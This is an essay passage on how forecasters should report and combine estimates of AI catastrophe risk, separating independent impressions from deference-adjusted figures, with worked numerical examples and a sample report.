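An earlier question asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that the world best matched a scenario of rapid progress, and the average expert said 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that an expert who expected 23% of the panel to choose the scenario would answer 23% whether they were almost sure of that share or barely leaning towards it. The Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now describes the figure as a prediction of what panelists will say. Surveys rarely ask people to predict opinions,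 and the answers are easily mistaken for opinions about the world.

The panel's members answer repeatedly and can also read the published medians between surveys, so their later answers may partly defer to the panel itself. The Institute already asks for written reasons, and it could add a separate box for the figure each person would give if they set aside other people's estimates. Estimize hides other people's forecasts until users have made their own, which would work here too, at least for new questions.

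### Discounts and exaggeration

Some people defer to experts but lower the experts' estimates. One forum user reports being persuaded by the arguments of people who know a lot about AI, then lowering the resulting estimate because of worries about social pressure in those people's circles. This user ends up near 5%, and fears that "deferring at a discount" encourages worried experts to give increasingly extreme numbers.

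Exaggerating an estimate to persuade a listener can make the listener discount later honest estimates. Suppose a listener starts at 10% and always moves halfway towards a forecaster's figure. If the forecaster honestly reports 40%, the listener ends up at 25%. To bring the listener to 40%, the forecaster would have to report 70%. Once the listener suspects this and starts moving only a quarter of the way, a report of 70% brings them to 25%. The next forecaster who honestly reports 40% moves them only to 17.5%.

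That shows experts have a motive, but it doesn't show that they act on it. Another user in the same discussion accepted that the incentive could exist but hadn't seen it at work. Experts also have reasons to understate a figure, such as wanting to seem sensible to people who think the risk is low. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" before Anthropic's stock market launch. Someone who suspects marketing will discount the estimate even if Hubinger was sincere.

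Giving both figures removes one honest reason for wanting to say a higher number. A forecaster who says only "15%" has already allowed for the sceptics. A listener who starts at 10% might take the 15% for an independent impression and move only halfway towards it because sceptics disagree. The listener would then end up at 12.5%, having counted the sceptics twice. The forecaster can prevent this by also giving the 40% and explaining that it is their independent impression.

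But impressions are easy to exaggerate. Nobody expects the forecaster to act on the 40%, so they lose nothing by inflating it to 60%. Grace's idea of a track record would help if people recorded impressions on questions with nearer deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar for forecasts when it checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so a listener has little reason to discount one group more than the other. However, accuracy on questions a few years ahead may be weak evidence of skill at judging extinction risk.

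### A report with both figures

A report should also specify which catastrophe the estimate refers to. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years at 46%. Either number could be listed as his P(doom). *If Anyone Builds It* adds that a single probability doesn't show whether the person thinks the world couldn't prevent a disaster or only that it won't, so the report should also say how the person assumes people will respond.

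With some details filled in, the forecaster might write:

> By my own reasoning, there is about a 40% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, if governments do roughly what they are doing now. I put the chance that dangerous conditions arise at 80%, that the safeguards then fail at 70%, and that nobody contains the damage at 70%. The figure for safeguards comes from ten past emergencies and could reasonably be 60% or 80%, which would make the total 34% or 45%. I wrote this down before I saw the estimates of three colleagues, whose judgment I trust as much as mine. They worked on the same question and got 5%, 5% and 10% before hearing anyone else's figure. Giving all four of us equal weight, I am 15% confident that it will happen, and I use that figure when I make decisions. We all relied on the same ten emergencies. The two colleagues at 5% also learned the subject from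 the same textbook, and counting them as one person would put me at about 18%. I ask anyone combining estimates to use my 40% and my colleagues' own figures, and to leave out the 15%.

Few interviewers would let anyone read all that aloud. The short version is "about 15%, though my own analysis comes out at 40%."
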